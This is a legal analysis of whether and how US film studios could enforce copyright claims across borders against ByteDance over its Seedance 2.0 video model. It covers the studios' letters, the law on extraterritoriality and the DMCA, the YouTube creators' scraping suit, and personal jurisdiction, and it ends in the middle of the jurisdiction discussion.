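# Enforcing US copyright claims against ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 across borders

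## What the studios accused Seedance 2.0 of, and who answers for it

Seedance 2.0 is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that generates short videos with sound from text, images, video and audio. ByteDance, the Beijing-based technology group that created TikTok, launched it on 12 February 2026. Social media soon filled with clips that showed film stars and well-known characters in scenes no studio had shot. On the day of the launch, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the major Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of mass copyright infringement. Over the next eight days, five of its member studios, and then the MPA itself, sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters. Such a letter is a private demand with no legal force of its own, but it can later help prove that the recipient knew of the problem.

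A US copyright generally gives its owner rights only in the United States, but ByteDance has its headquarters in China and at first offered Seedance 2.0 only there. To enforce its copyright against ByteDance, a studio has to show that US law covers the conduct and that a US court has jurisdiction over the company. If it wins, it still has to collect any money awarded or get the company to change its behavior. Each of these steps depends on what ByteDance allegedly did and which company in the group did it.

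### The model and the first clips

A user of Seedance 2.0 can combine a written prompt with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, according to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). The model returns a clip of up to 15 seconds, with several camera shots and a stereo soundtrack. It can also alter a character or a plot element in an existing video, or continue the video past its last frame. ByteDance's technical report *Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives the output resolution as 480p or 720p, well below cinema quality.

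This design lets a protected character enter a video in two ways, which is important in a copyright case. The user may upload a picture or clip of the character for the model to work from, or may only type a name or description. In the second case, the character's appearance has to come from what the model learned in training.

A clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt made Seedance famous in Hollywood. The director Ruairi Robinson posted it on X and said it came from a two-line prompt, Screen Daily reported. The software developer Aron Peterson doubted that text alone had produced it, because the examples of reference video on ByteDance's website included a fight that stuntmen had performed in front of a green screen. The clip is a poor example of what the studios complain about, because nobody can hold a copyright in an actor's face. Claims over a likeness belong to the actor and rest on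 other law, which is why the actors' union SAG-AFTRA protested separately about its members' voices and likenesses. The studios object to clips like the invented finales for *Game of Thrones* and the brawls between Thanos and Superman, which Davies described in the Los Angeles Times article *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*.

Accounts of where people could use the model differ mostly in the names they give. Screen Daily reported a launch through Dreamina, ByteDance's platform for AI-made images and video, and Doubao, its AI assistant. The research team lists Doubao, Jimeng and Volcano Engine; Jimeng is Dreamina's Chinese counterpart, and Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud service for businesses. Four days after the launch, Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates* that the model was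 available only in China. As far as the reporting shows, American audiences first encountered Seedance through clips on social media, not through a service ByteDance offered them.

ByteDance announced at launch that anyone who wanted to use a real person's portrait as a reference needed identity verification or prior legal authorization. The announcement contains no equivalent rule for fictional characters.

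### Training, output and the two kinds of infringement

US copyright law gives the owner of a film or series exclusive rights, including the rights to copy it, distribute copies and make new works derived from it. Protection can extend to a distinctive character as well as to the footage. Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes, unless an exception applies. AI developers usually rely on fair use, which lets courts excuse some unlicensed uses after weighing factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original.

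A copyright owner can bring two separate claims against the developer of a video model. The training claim concerns the videos that the developer copies onto its own machines and uses to adjust the model's internal numbers until it can produce similar material. On this theory, those copies infringe even if no user ever generates an infringing clip. The output claim concerns the generated clips. A clip with a recognizable Darth Vader in it reproduces protected elements of *Star Wars*, regardless of what the developer did beforehand. One claim can succeed where the other fails, for example if a court finds that training was fair use but that particular clips were not.

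The claims also require different evidence. Anyone can save an output and compare it with the original, but the training material is on the developer's servers. ByteDance has not disclosed Seedance's training data or methods, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

Direct infringement means doing the forbidden act oneself. Secondary infringement means being liable for someone else's infringement, for instance because a company encouraged its customers to infringe, or because it profited from infringement that it had the right and ability to stop. This distinction causes little trouble for the training claim, since users play no part in building a model. It is harder to apply to outputs, because a user writes the prompt and perhaps uploads a film still, but ByteDance's software makes the video on ByteDance's computers. A court could find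 that the user, the company or both did the copying.

### From the first statement to the MPA's letter

The Motion Picture Association (2026) made few of these distinctions in its statement of 12 February. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, said that Seedance 2.0 had in a single day made unauthorized use of US copyrighted works "on a massive scale", and that ByteDance had launched it "without meaningful safeguards against infringement". He named no film and did not mention training. The association's members are Netflix, Paramount, Amazon (through Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios), Sony Pictures, Universal, Disney and Warner Bros. Discovery. Under US law only the owner of a right can sue over its infringement, and the owners here are the studios. Their individual letters were therefore closer to groundwork for a lawsuit than any statement the association could make for them.

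Disney was the first studio to write to ByteDance, sending a letter to its global general counsel, John Rogovin, on 13 February. The letter alleged that ByteDance had used Disney's works to train the model and had supplied the service "with a pirated library of Disney's copyrighted characters", according to Axios' *Disney sends cease and desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*. Disney's outside lawyer, David Singer, accused ByteDance of reproducing and distributing the characters and making derivative works from them. These terms come from the copyright statute and describe ByteDance as the direct infringer.

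Paramount Skydance followed on Saturday 14 February with a letter from its head of intellectual property, Gabriel Miller, as Resonate's *Stealing Isn’t Innovation* (2026) reported. The letter was addressed to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, and, unlike Disney's, also covered Seedream, the company's image generator. TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models* quotes Paramount as calling it "self-evident" that its works had gone into training. As evidence, the studio said the tools routinely produced images and video that closely resembled its franchises.

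Two letters went out on Tuesday 17 February. In one, Wayne Smith, a senior lawyer at Warner Bros., reminded Rogovin, a former general counsel of the studio, that he had spent years protecting the same properties. TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, ‘Game of Thrones’* quotes Smith's claim that Seedance came "pre-loaded" with the studio's characters by "a deliberate design choice". The Decoder's *Warner Bros. says Bytedance deliberately trained Seedance on its characters* adds *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings* to the franchises that users had recreated. ByteDance had by then promised safeguards, which Smith took as a sign that the two companies might settle the matter "business to business". Particle.news' *Hollywood Escalates Against ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as Netflix Threatens Immediate Lawsuit* summarizes the studio's concrete demands, which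 were still broad.

Netflix was the only studio to threaten "immediate litigation", and its letter, which TechRadar also dates to 17 February, most resembles the outline of a complaint. Netflix's director of litigation, Mindy LeMoine, called Seedance a "high-speed piracy engine", according to TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*. Netflix gave ByteDance three days. The Statesman's *Netflix demands ByteDance stop Seedance AI from recreating its biggest hits* reported that Netflix alleged both direct and secondary infringement. It also rejected a fair use defense in advance, arguing that ByteDance was using Netflix's works to build a competing commercial product that reproduces them.

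Sony Pictures wrote to ByteDance on Wednesday 18 February. Its general counsel, Jill Ratner, dismissed the safeguards ByteDance had promised by then and warned against "half-baked measures", according to TheWrap's *Sony Joins Hollywood’s Cease-and-Desist Barrage Against ByteDance*. LatestLY reported that she concluded the infringement was willful because of the "complete lack of observable copyright guardrails at launch". Guardrails are filters and similar measures that stop a model from producing protected characters or real people's likenesses.

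The MPA sent Rogovin its own letter on Friday 20 February, its first to a major AI firm. It included examples of Seedance videos that contained its members' characters and asked for more than "general statements", according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*.

| Sender and date (2026) | Works that the reports name | Theory | Demands and deadline | Source |
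|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney, 13 February | Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu, Peter Griffin of *Family Guy* | Training and output | Guardrails against videos with its characters; no deadline reported | Axios, TheWrap |
| Paramount Skydance, 14 February | *The Godfather*, *Star Trek*, *South Park*, *Dora the Explorer*, *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* | Training and output | No use of its works to train or generate; removal of infringing results; no deadline reported | TheWrap |
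| Warner Bros. Discovery, 17 February | Superman, Batman, *Game of Thrones*, *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings* | Training and output | Stop training on its works, identify the datasets, block sharing of infringing clips, deal with licensing to third parties; no deadline reported | Particle.news, The Decoder |
| Netflix, 17 February | *Stranger Things*, *Squid Game*, *Bridgerton*, *KPop Demon Hunters* | Training and output, direct and secondary | Stop generating such clips, purge training data and existing clips, list every instance, cut off third-party users; three days | The Statesman |
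| Sony Pictures, 18 February | *Breaking Bad*, the *Spider-Verse* films | Training and output | Remove its works from the training data; effective guardrails; no deadline reported | TheWrap, LatestLY |
| MPA, 20 February | Characters from members' works | Training and output | Written confirmation of the specific steps ByteDance has taken; 27 February | Axios, Davies |

Universal and Amazon are missing from the table. When the MPA sent its letter, Axios listed the five studios above as having already written. The Batch later counted six studios but did not name them, so a sixth may have sent a letter that the press did not cover. On the available evidence, Universal took part only through the MPA. Its parent, NBCUniversal, had joined Disney in suing the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and had later joined Disney and Warner Bros. Discovery in suing MiniMax, a Chinese developer of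 video models. Reluctance to confront AI companies therefore does not explain Universal's absence.

Those lawsuits may also explain the mistaken claim that Disney "sued" ByteDance in February 2026. Disney sent a letter but filed nothing in court that month, and Netflix filed nothing either when its three-day deadline passed. On 6 March the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), an advisory service for businesses, still knew of no notable lawsuit over Seedance 2.0. The MPA's letter led instead to an agreement with ByteDance in August, reported in Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026).

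### Whether the users or the product infringes

ByteDance answered the first letters by promising to prevent the unauthorized use of intellectual property and likenesses "by users", which implies a legal position that users are the infringers. Under that position, ByteDance would face at most a claim for secondary infringement, and it could present new filters as a responsible reaction to other people's misconduct.

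The MPA rejected this description, calling infringement a "feature, not a bug" of Seedance. According to Davies, it cited three acts by ByteDance: training the model on the studios' works without consent, which the MPA called a necessary first step toward infringing output; releasing the service without guardrails; and reproducing and distributing infringing content "by its own conduct". Warner Bros. had made the same argument three days earlier, saying that users were "merely building on" an infringement that ByteDance had already committed. *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the studio also described a habit among AI companies of using other people's characters to attract attention at launch and adding safeguards once lawyers write to them.

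The studios infer from Seedance's clips that ByteDance trained the model on their works. A model that draws a detailed Grogu from a text prompt almost certainly learned from pictures of Grogu, but the clip is much weaker evidence of where those pictures came from. ByteDance could have copied whole films, trailers, or fan-made clips from social media, and the answer affects which works a studio can list in a complaint and how it proves the copying. The inference is also weaker for any clip whose maker uploaded a reference image. Warner Bros. asked ByteDance to identify its datasets, and Netflix asked for a full list of infringing outputs, which is information that ByteDance holds and the studios lack.

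Netflix made a more direct allegation about the model's outputs, that ByteDance had promoted *Bridgerton*-style videos with #Bridgerton tags from official accounts, including @BytePlusGlobal. If that is accurate, ByteDance advertised the model with the material at issue, and a court would not need to examine how the model works to see it. Such promotion supports a claim that ByteDance encouraged its users to infringe, and it weakens the suggestion that the company merely failed to foresee what they would do.

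A studio's lawyer would probably also quote ByteDance's technical report, in which the research team compares video-editing tools and credits Seedance 2.0 with "more accurate results for well-known IP references". "IP" here most naturally means famous franchises and characters, although the team also uses it as a label for one of its image-to-video scores. Even with that meaning, the line shows only that ByteDance's evaluators checked how well the model handled famous material and counted accuracy as a merit. Users supply the references when editing, so the line gives little support to the training claim.

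The missing guardrails are more ambiguous than the studios suggest in their letters. US law does not in itself require a developer to install filters, and a model without them infringes only if someone's copying is unlawful. Their absence matters as evidence of ByteDance's attitude, which is how Sony used it. ByteDance's promise to add them matters too, because a company that can block Superman within days will find it difficult to argue later that it had no control over what its users made. Warner Bros. asked why safeguards that ByteDance could introduce so quickly were missing at launch.

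### The companies behind the name

The studios addressed their letters to ByteDance's chief executive and its general counsel. That is enough for a letter, but a lawsuit has to name legal persons, and "ByteDance" is a group of them. The parent, ByteDance Ltd., is a Cayman Islands company, although the group runs its business from Beijing. ByteDance Inc. is its US subsidiary. The technical report credits Seedance 2.0 to "ByteDance Seed", which is a research team, not a company that can be sued. A plaintiff would first have to find out who employs the team's members and who owns the computers used for training.

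The group also offers the model through several channels, which do not all serve the same customers:

- Doubao and Jimeng serve consumers in China, and Volcano Engine sells access to businesses there. These are the channels in ByteDance's technical report.
- CapCut, ByteDance's video-editing app, added the model in spring 2026 for paying users in the United States, Japan, parts of Europe and several other regions, according to The Batch. App stores have listed a Singapore company, Bytedance Pte. Ltd., as the app's developer.
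- Dreamina offers the model on the web to users outside China.
- BytePlus, the group's Singapore-based arm for business customers abroad, sells access through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets other companies build the model into their own products. One of these outside providers, Higgsfield.ai, charged $0.30 per second of video.

The API makes it harder to determine who is responsible. CapCut blocks uploaded images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters, but The Batch found it unclear whether ByteDance's safeguards extended to videos made through third-party providers. Netflix had asked ByteDance to cut off such providers, and Warner Bros. had also raised third-party licensing. An outside firm that takes the user's prompt and delivers the finished clip is another possible defendant, and may be easier to reach than a company in Beijing or Singapore.

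None of the reported accusations concerns TikTok's US joint venture. A 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up control of the app or face a ban, and in January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, took over US user data, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the company, while Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX hold 15 percent each. Companies controlled by ByteDance continued to run TikTok's US advertising and online shopping. ByteDance's minority stake in the joint venture is an asset with a connection to the United States, but it does not make the joint venture liable for a model that ByteDance built.

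Similar caution applies to ByteDance Inc. A US subsidiary is convenient to sue, but American courts treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate persons, and neither is liable for the other's acts merely because one owns the other. A studio would have to tie ByteDance Inc. to the training, operation or marketing of Seedance, and no published account of the letters does so. In February, when the studios wrote, only users in China could use the service that generated Seedance's videos. The output claim changed in the spring, when Americans could pay to generate videos in CapCut.

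## Which acts US copyright law covers when the developer is in China

Section 501(b) of the Copyright Act allows only owners of exclusive rights to sue for infringement, so the studios, not the MPA, would have to bring a case over Seedance. A company with an exclusive license counts as the owner of the right it has licensed. Each studio could sue only over its own works and would have to prove its ownership of every title it included. The credits do not always establish ownership. Sony Pictures Animation made *KPop Demon Hunters*, for example, but Netflix released the film and named it in its letter.

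In an earlier copyright case, Beijing Meishe Network Technology sued TikTok over video-editing code that a former employee had taken to ByteDance. TikTok argued that Meishe had never acquired the rights from its partial owner, but Judge Susan Illston rejected that argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Can't Escape Trial in Copyright Suit Over Video Tech*. She also ruled out one version of the code because Meishe had not registered it, and she ruled for the parent company, ByteDance Ltd., on the claims against it.

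The owner of a US work must also register it with the Copyright Office before suing, under section 411(a). Since *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), a pending application has not been enough. Large studios routinely register their films and series. A character such as Grogu usually has no separate registration, so the studio would rely on the registered episodes in which the character appears. Small creators who never register their work may be unable to sue for infringement.

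### Acts inside and outside the United States

American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. They apply this presumption against extraterritoriality in two steps. A court first looks in the statute for a clear sign that it applies abroad. If there is none, the court identifies the statute's "focus", meaning the conduct Congress wanted to regulate or the interests it wanted to protect, and asks where the conduct relevant to that focus took place. If it took place in the United States, the claim can go ahead even if other conduct occurred abroad.

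The Supreme Court tightened the second step in *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023). Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for heavy machinery, had won about $96 million from former distributors in Europe that sold copies under its trademarks, mostly to buyers outside the United States. All nine justices agreed to set the award aside, but for different reasons. Five held that a claim depends on where the conduct occurred, whatever its effects in the United States. The other four would have allowed claims over foreign sales that were likely to confuse American consumers. *Abitron* was a trademark case, but the same presumption applies to copyright, so a studio cannot establish US infringement for copying done in Beijing by showing that it lost money in the United States.

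Copyright law already had a similar rule. *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* (1994) concerned foreign video sales of the Beatles film *Yellow Submarine* that a company in the United States had authorized. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that US copyright law does not cover infringement that takes place entirely abroad, even if someone in the United States authorized it. By the same reasoning, a ByteDance manager in California would not infringe merely by approving training in China.

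A company outside the United States can infringe copyright inside it. Poland's public broadcaster, Telewizja Polska, had granted Spanski Enterprises an exclusive license to its programs in the Americas, yet it let American viewers watch 51 episodes on its own website. The broadcaster argued that it had acted only in Poland, where it ran the site. In *Spanski v. Telewizja Polska* (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the broadcaster had performed the episodes in the United States because they played on American screens.

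Under the predicate-act doctrine, an infringement in the United States can also entitle the copyright owner to profits made abroad. In *Los Angeles News Service v. Reuters* (1998), a news agency had copied footage of the 1992 Los Angeles riots in New York and sent it to broadcasters overseas. The Ninth Circuit let the owner seek the agency's foreign profits because the first copy was a complete infringement in the United States. But in *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), the appeals court in Chicago refused to apply the doctrine against a Chinese radio maker because Motorola had not proved that Hytera's engineers took its code from servers in the United States rather than one in Malaysia.

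### Four places where the copying could happen

If ByteDance gathered its training videos in China and trained Seedance 2.0 on servers there, *Subafilms* rules out a US claim over the training because all the copying took place abroad. A studio might answer that the finished model contains copies of its films, and that ByteDance brings those copies into the US if it runs the model on American servers. That argument depends on how much of any film can be recovered from the model and where the servers for American customers are, neither of which ByteDance has disclosed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a training claim against MiniMax, another Chinese developer, survived the early stage of the case. At that stage, however, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and does not establish where the copying happened.

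The studios' position is somewhat stronger if ByteDance copied the films from an American source. But when a computer in Beijing downloads a film from a server in Virginia, the lasting copy is made in Beijing, and ByteDance would argue that the reproduction happened there. A studio has a stronger claim if the first copy was made on a machine in the United States, such as a rented cloud server or a computer at ByteDance Inc. in California. The training claim then survives for that copy, even if ByteDance sent it to China and did all the training there. The studio could also invoke the predicate-act doctrine to claim a share of Seedance's foreign earnings, but it would have to connect those earnings to the copy.

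A clip that Seedance generates in China for a user in China gives a studio no output claim under US law. This was the usual situation in February 2026, when ByteDance offered the model only in China. Making the clips that alarmed Hollywood therefore did not infringe a US copyright, though the clips were good evidence of what the model could do. Posting a clip where Americans can watch it is a separate act that may infringe in the United States, whether the poster is a user on X or ByteDance itself. This makes Netflix's complaint about *Bridgerton*-style posts from official accounts more important. If Americans could watch those posts, *Spanski* supports treating them as ByteDance's own acts in the United States.

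The output claim is strongest when a user in California generates a clip and receives it there, which became possible when CapCut added the model in the spring. *Spanski* helps, but its facts differ somewhat. The Polish broadcaster offered the same episodes to everyone, whereas Seedance makes a clip for one customer, so ByteDance could deny that sending it is a performance "to the public". The studio would do better to rely mainly on its right to control copying, because the clip ends up as a file on a device in California. It could not use the February clips for this claim and would need ones that people generated in the United States after the launch there, when ByteDance had already added some guardrails.

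### Blaming the users, and fair use

ByteDance attributed infringement to its users, and a Supreme Court decision of 25 March 2026 strengthened that position. In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies had sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing pirated music, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) lists the decision among the year's most important because it limited contributory liability, the form of secondary infringement that rests on helping or encouraging others to infringe. The Court held that a provider is liable in this way only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowingly serving customers who infringe is not enough. A plaintiff can show that intent by proving that the provider either induced the infringement or tailored the service to it.

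Before *Cox*, a studio could have argued that ByteDance knew about the infringement once it received the studio's cease-and-desist letter, and therefore contributed to every infringing clip it let users make afterward. That argument is now much weaker. A studio would also struggle to show that ByteDance tailored Seedance to infringement, because Seedance has many lawful uses, such as making advertisements and original short films. Inducement is the more promising claim, and the reported *Bridgerton* promotions are the best public evidence for it.

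*Cox* did not change vicarious liability, the form of secondary infringement based on control and profit. ByteDance runs Seedance on its own systems, can refuse prompts and charges for the service. Those facts would help the studios argue vicarious liability, but they would have to set them out in detail. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), a judge let authors pursue a contributory claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA but dismissed their vicarious claim, with permission to amend it, because they had alleged neither control nor a direct financial benefit. Both kinds of secondary infringement also require an underlying infringement that US law covers. A user who makes a Superman clip in Shanghai and keeps it there has not infringed a US copyright, so ByteDance cannot be secondarily liable for that clip in the United States.

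A claim of direct infringement avoids *Cox*. ByteDance's software produces the video, while an internet provider carries files that its customers chose. Courts in California ask whether the defendant's own conduct caused the copying, and ByteDance would argue that the user caused it by writing the prompt. This argument is much stronger for a clip based on an uploaded film still than for one made from a character's name alone. The MPA had already accused ByteDance of direct infringement a month before *Cox*, and the decision gives the studios a strong reason to keep it as the main claim in any complaint.

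Even where US law covers the copying, ByteDance can plead fair use, and the law on AI training is unsettled. In a separate lawsuit over an older video model, ByteDance Inc. (2026) called training "quintessential fair use" and cited *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two 2025 rulings by trial judges in San Francisco. Both judges accepted fair use for training language models on books, but with limits. The *Bartz* judge did not excuse the pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. The *Kadrey* judge wrote that training would often be unlawful if the output flooded the market for the originals. A third trial judge, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), rejected fair use for an AI research tool that competed with the source of its training material. None of these rulings binds another court. The two book cases also offer little guidance on Seedance's outputs,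 because neither was about a model that gave users recognizable copies of the plaintiffs' works. A clip that reproduces Darth Vader's appearance and behavior is harder to defend than a training copy that no customer sees.

### Breaking a digital lock

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. This anti-circumvention claim is separate from an infringement claim. The copyright owner does not need to have registered the work, and the defendant may be unable to rely on fair use, as ByteDance Inc. has complained in court. The claim is also attractive to a studio facing a developer in China because the technical measure may be in the United States even if the person who bypasses it is not.

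*Cadence v. Yunjing* shows how much that can matter. Cadence, a Californian company that sells software for designing chips and circuit boards, accused the Chinese makers of Narwal robot vacuums of using cracked copies more than 200,000 times. A legitimate customer installs a license manager on its own server and enters a license file, which Cadence generates and keeps in San Jose. The defendants allegedly used counterfeit license files. They said they had no staff, equipment or operations in the United States, and that the cracked software ran without an internet connection.

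On 17 March 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss Cadence's case (*Order re Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). She accepted that US copyright law does not apply to acts entirely abroad. At the second step of the test, she identified circumvention as the focus of section 1201, so she had to decide where it had happened. The defendants argued that the lock was the license manager, which customers install on their own machines, while Cadence pointed to its license file. The judge treated the two together as one measure and held that breaking it was a domestic act because part of it was in California. She drew on the Ninth Circuit's unpublished 2024 decision in *Superama v. Tokyo Broadcasting System*, where the court had stressed "the location of the lock, not the location of the tool".

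Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes the result as correct but "sweeping". Under the court's reasoning, a copyright owner that runs part of its access control through an American server can bring a DMCA claim over circumvention anywhere in the world. Other judges may hesitate to go that far, because the ruling comes from a trial court at an early stage of the case and relies on Supreme Court cases from before *Abitron*. A defendant could now argue that *Abitron* makes the place of the conduct decisive, and that someone who loads a counterfeit file onto a computer in Shenzhen acts in Shenzhen, wherever the genuine file is kept.

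If *Cadence* holds up, it would help the studios. Streaming services encrypt their films, and a viewer's device needs a key before it can play them. If ByteDance's engineers in Beijing had bypassed a system that issued its keys from the United States, a studio could argue that the violation was domestic, even though US law did not reach the training.

### The YouTube creators' case against ByteDance Inc.

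ByteDance's US subsidiary is already defending an anti-circumvention claim in a case that doesn't involve Seedance or the studios. Ted Entertainment, the company behind the YouTube channel h3h3 Productions, and two creators of golf videos sued ByteDance Inc. in San Francisco on 23 December 2025. They allege that the company trained MagicVideo, an earlier text-to-video model, on videos taken from YouTube, and they want to represent other American creators in the same position.

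The lawsuit centers on HD-VILA-100M, a dataset that Microsoft Research Asia compiled in 2021. It contains links and time stamps for about 100 million clips from some 3.1 million YouTube videos, but not the videos themselves, so anyone training a model on it has to download them from YouTube. The creators suing ByteDance Inc. say it did this with yt-dlp, a free download program, and with virtual machines that kept changing their IP addresses so that YouTube would not block them.

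In its first motion to dismiss, on 1 April 2026, ByteDance Inc. argued that the creators had not alleged any circumvention in the United States, because they had not specified who downloaded the videos or where. It cited *Synopsys v. Ubiquiti* (2018), in which a judge reasoned that an engineer who uses counterfeit keys in the United States would violate the DMCA, but a person abroad who removes the protection before American users open the file would not. The company also argued that circumvention itself had not injured the creators, that the locks belonged to YouTube rather than to them, and that any claim might be too late because the dataset was more than three years old.

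The creators filed an amended complaint on 13 April. ByteDance Inc. (2026) filed a reply in support of its new motion on 27 August, but the reply has no section on territory. The territorial argument was always harder for ByteDance Inc., which has its headquarters in San Jose, than it would be for ByteDance Ltd. and its engineers in Beijing.

Most of the reply concerns the difference between access and copying. Section 1201 prohibits breaking a lock that controls access to a work, but it does not prohibit breaking one that only prevents copying. (Selling tools for either purpose can be illegal.) ByteDance Inc. argued that anyone can watch the creators' videos for free, so YouTube's measures could only be restricting copying. It went through them one at a time:

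| YouTube's measure | What it does | ByteDance Inc.'s objection |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling cipher | Hides the address of the video file | It restricts fetching the file, not watching the video |
| Address blocking and rate limits | Stop computers that send too many requests | They respond to unusual traffic and are no condition for viewing |
| CAPTCHA tests | Challenge visitors that look automated | Only some visitors ever see one |
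| Session-bound links | Expire after a limited time | The YouTube player handles them without the viewer noticing |
| Proof-of-origin tokens | Confirm that a request comes from a genuine player | They concern retrieval of the file, not public viewing |

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley let the case proceed on 2 October 2026. She found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. The finding on harm answers the argument about injury. The finding on circumvention means that at least one of the measures could count as an access control, which is enough for the claim to proceed. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) also describes the ruling as covering the use of YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo.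 The creators still have to prove that ByteDance Inc. took their videos and circumvented an access control to do it.

The decision fits a pattern in 2026. In January, the judge in *Cordova v. Huneault* accepted that YouTube's rolling cipher could be an access control even though the public can watch the videos. McCarthy (2026) criticized that ruling as a step toward letting the DMCA replace ordinary copyright law for public material (*This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*). In August, the judge in a case against the music generator Suno allowed record companies to add a rolling-cipher claim despite the same objection about copying (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno*, 2026). Similar claims by video creators have survived against Snap (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026) and the video-model developer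 Runway (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*).

Using someone else's tool may not be a defense either. In Reddit's suit against the data-scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity, the judge held that Reddit had plausibly accused Perplexity of circumvention because Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries itself, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The creators could make the same argument against a company that runs yt-dlp.

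Some claims have failed. In *Hattler v. Ashton* (2017), on which ByteDance Inc. relied heavily, a judge in Los Angeles dismissed a claim over videos that were already free to stream. Techdirt reported that in July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's section 1201 suit over the scraping of its search results, though Google may file again. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes a ruling that a robots.txt file, which website owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away, does not count as a lock.

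A studio could make a stronger case than the YouTube creators if ByteDance had copied films from encrypted discs or subscription streams. In its reply, ByteDance Inc. conceded that encryption can control both access and copying when nobody can view the work without decrypting it. It made the concession while distinguishing *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), in which the Ninth Circuit dealt with that kind of encryption on film discs. The studio would also control or license the encryption, so the objection that the protection belongs to YouTube would not apply. For trailers and clips on YouTube, the studio would have to rely on the same disputed theory as the creators.

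None of the studios' letters, as the press reported them, accused ByteDance of circumventing copy protection. That claim depends on how ByteDance obtained the films, which the studios do not know. If it took them from pirate sites, somebody else had probably removed the protection already, and courts have held that section 1201(a)(1) does not cover later use of an unprotected file. Disney's accusation that ByteDance used a "pirated library" could therefore help the studio against a fair use defense while making an anti-circumvention claim harder to prove.

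## Whether a US court has power over a Chinese developer

A studio that can point to an infringement in the United States still needs a court with power over the company responsible. This power, called personal jurisdiction, takes two forms. A court with general jurisdiction over a company can hear any claim against it, wherever the events took place. Since *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), a corporation has normally faced general jurisdiction only where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters. A court with specific jurisdiction can hear only claims that arise from or relate to the defendant's own dealings with the place where the court sits.

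ByteDance Inc. is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so courts in both states have general jurisdiction over it. No American court has general jurisdiction over ByteDance Ltd., a Cayman Islands company run from Beijing, or over the group's Singapore companies. The US subsidiary does not change that, because in *Daimler* the Supreme Court refused to treat a German carmaker as at home in California merely because its American subsidiary sold many cars there. A studio therefore needs specific jurisdiction to sue the companies most likely to have built Seedance 2.0.

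A defendant has to object to jurisdiction in its first response to the lawsuit or lose the objection. If it objects, the plaintiff has to establish jurisdiction, but the burden is light at the start. In *Yangtze Memory Technologies Inc* (2025), the federal trial court for northern California applied the usual rule that when the judge decides without hearing witnesses, the plaintiff needs only a prima facie showing, meaning evidence that would be enough if the judge believed it. The defendant can contest jurisdiction again later, when the plaintiff has to prove it.

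### Adding up contacts across the country

A federal court usually has only as much power over a defendant as the courts of the state where it sits. A studio that sued in Los Angeles would therefore have to show that ByteDance had dealings with California specifically. That can be difficult when a foreign company's American customers are spread across fifty states. Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure addresses this problem by letting a court count the company's contacts with the United States as a whole.

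The law firm Wiley's *Ninth Circuit Recognizes ‘Catch All’ Jurisdiction Over Foreign-Based Internet IP Infringers* (2022) lists three conditions. The claim must arise under federal law, as copyright claims do. No state may have general jurisdiction over the defendant. And the defendant must have purposefully done business in the United States, or aimed its conduct there, so that a lawsuit is fair under the Constitution. The rule itself is stricter on the second condition, because it excludes a defendant if any state's courts have general or specific jurisdiction over it. In practice, the Ninth Circuit treats that condition as met unless the defendant names a state where the plaintiff could have sued it, which few defendants want to do.

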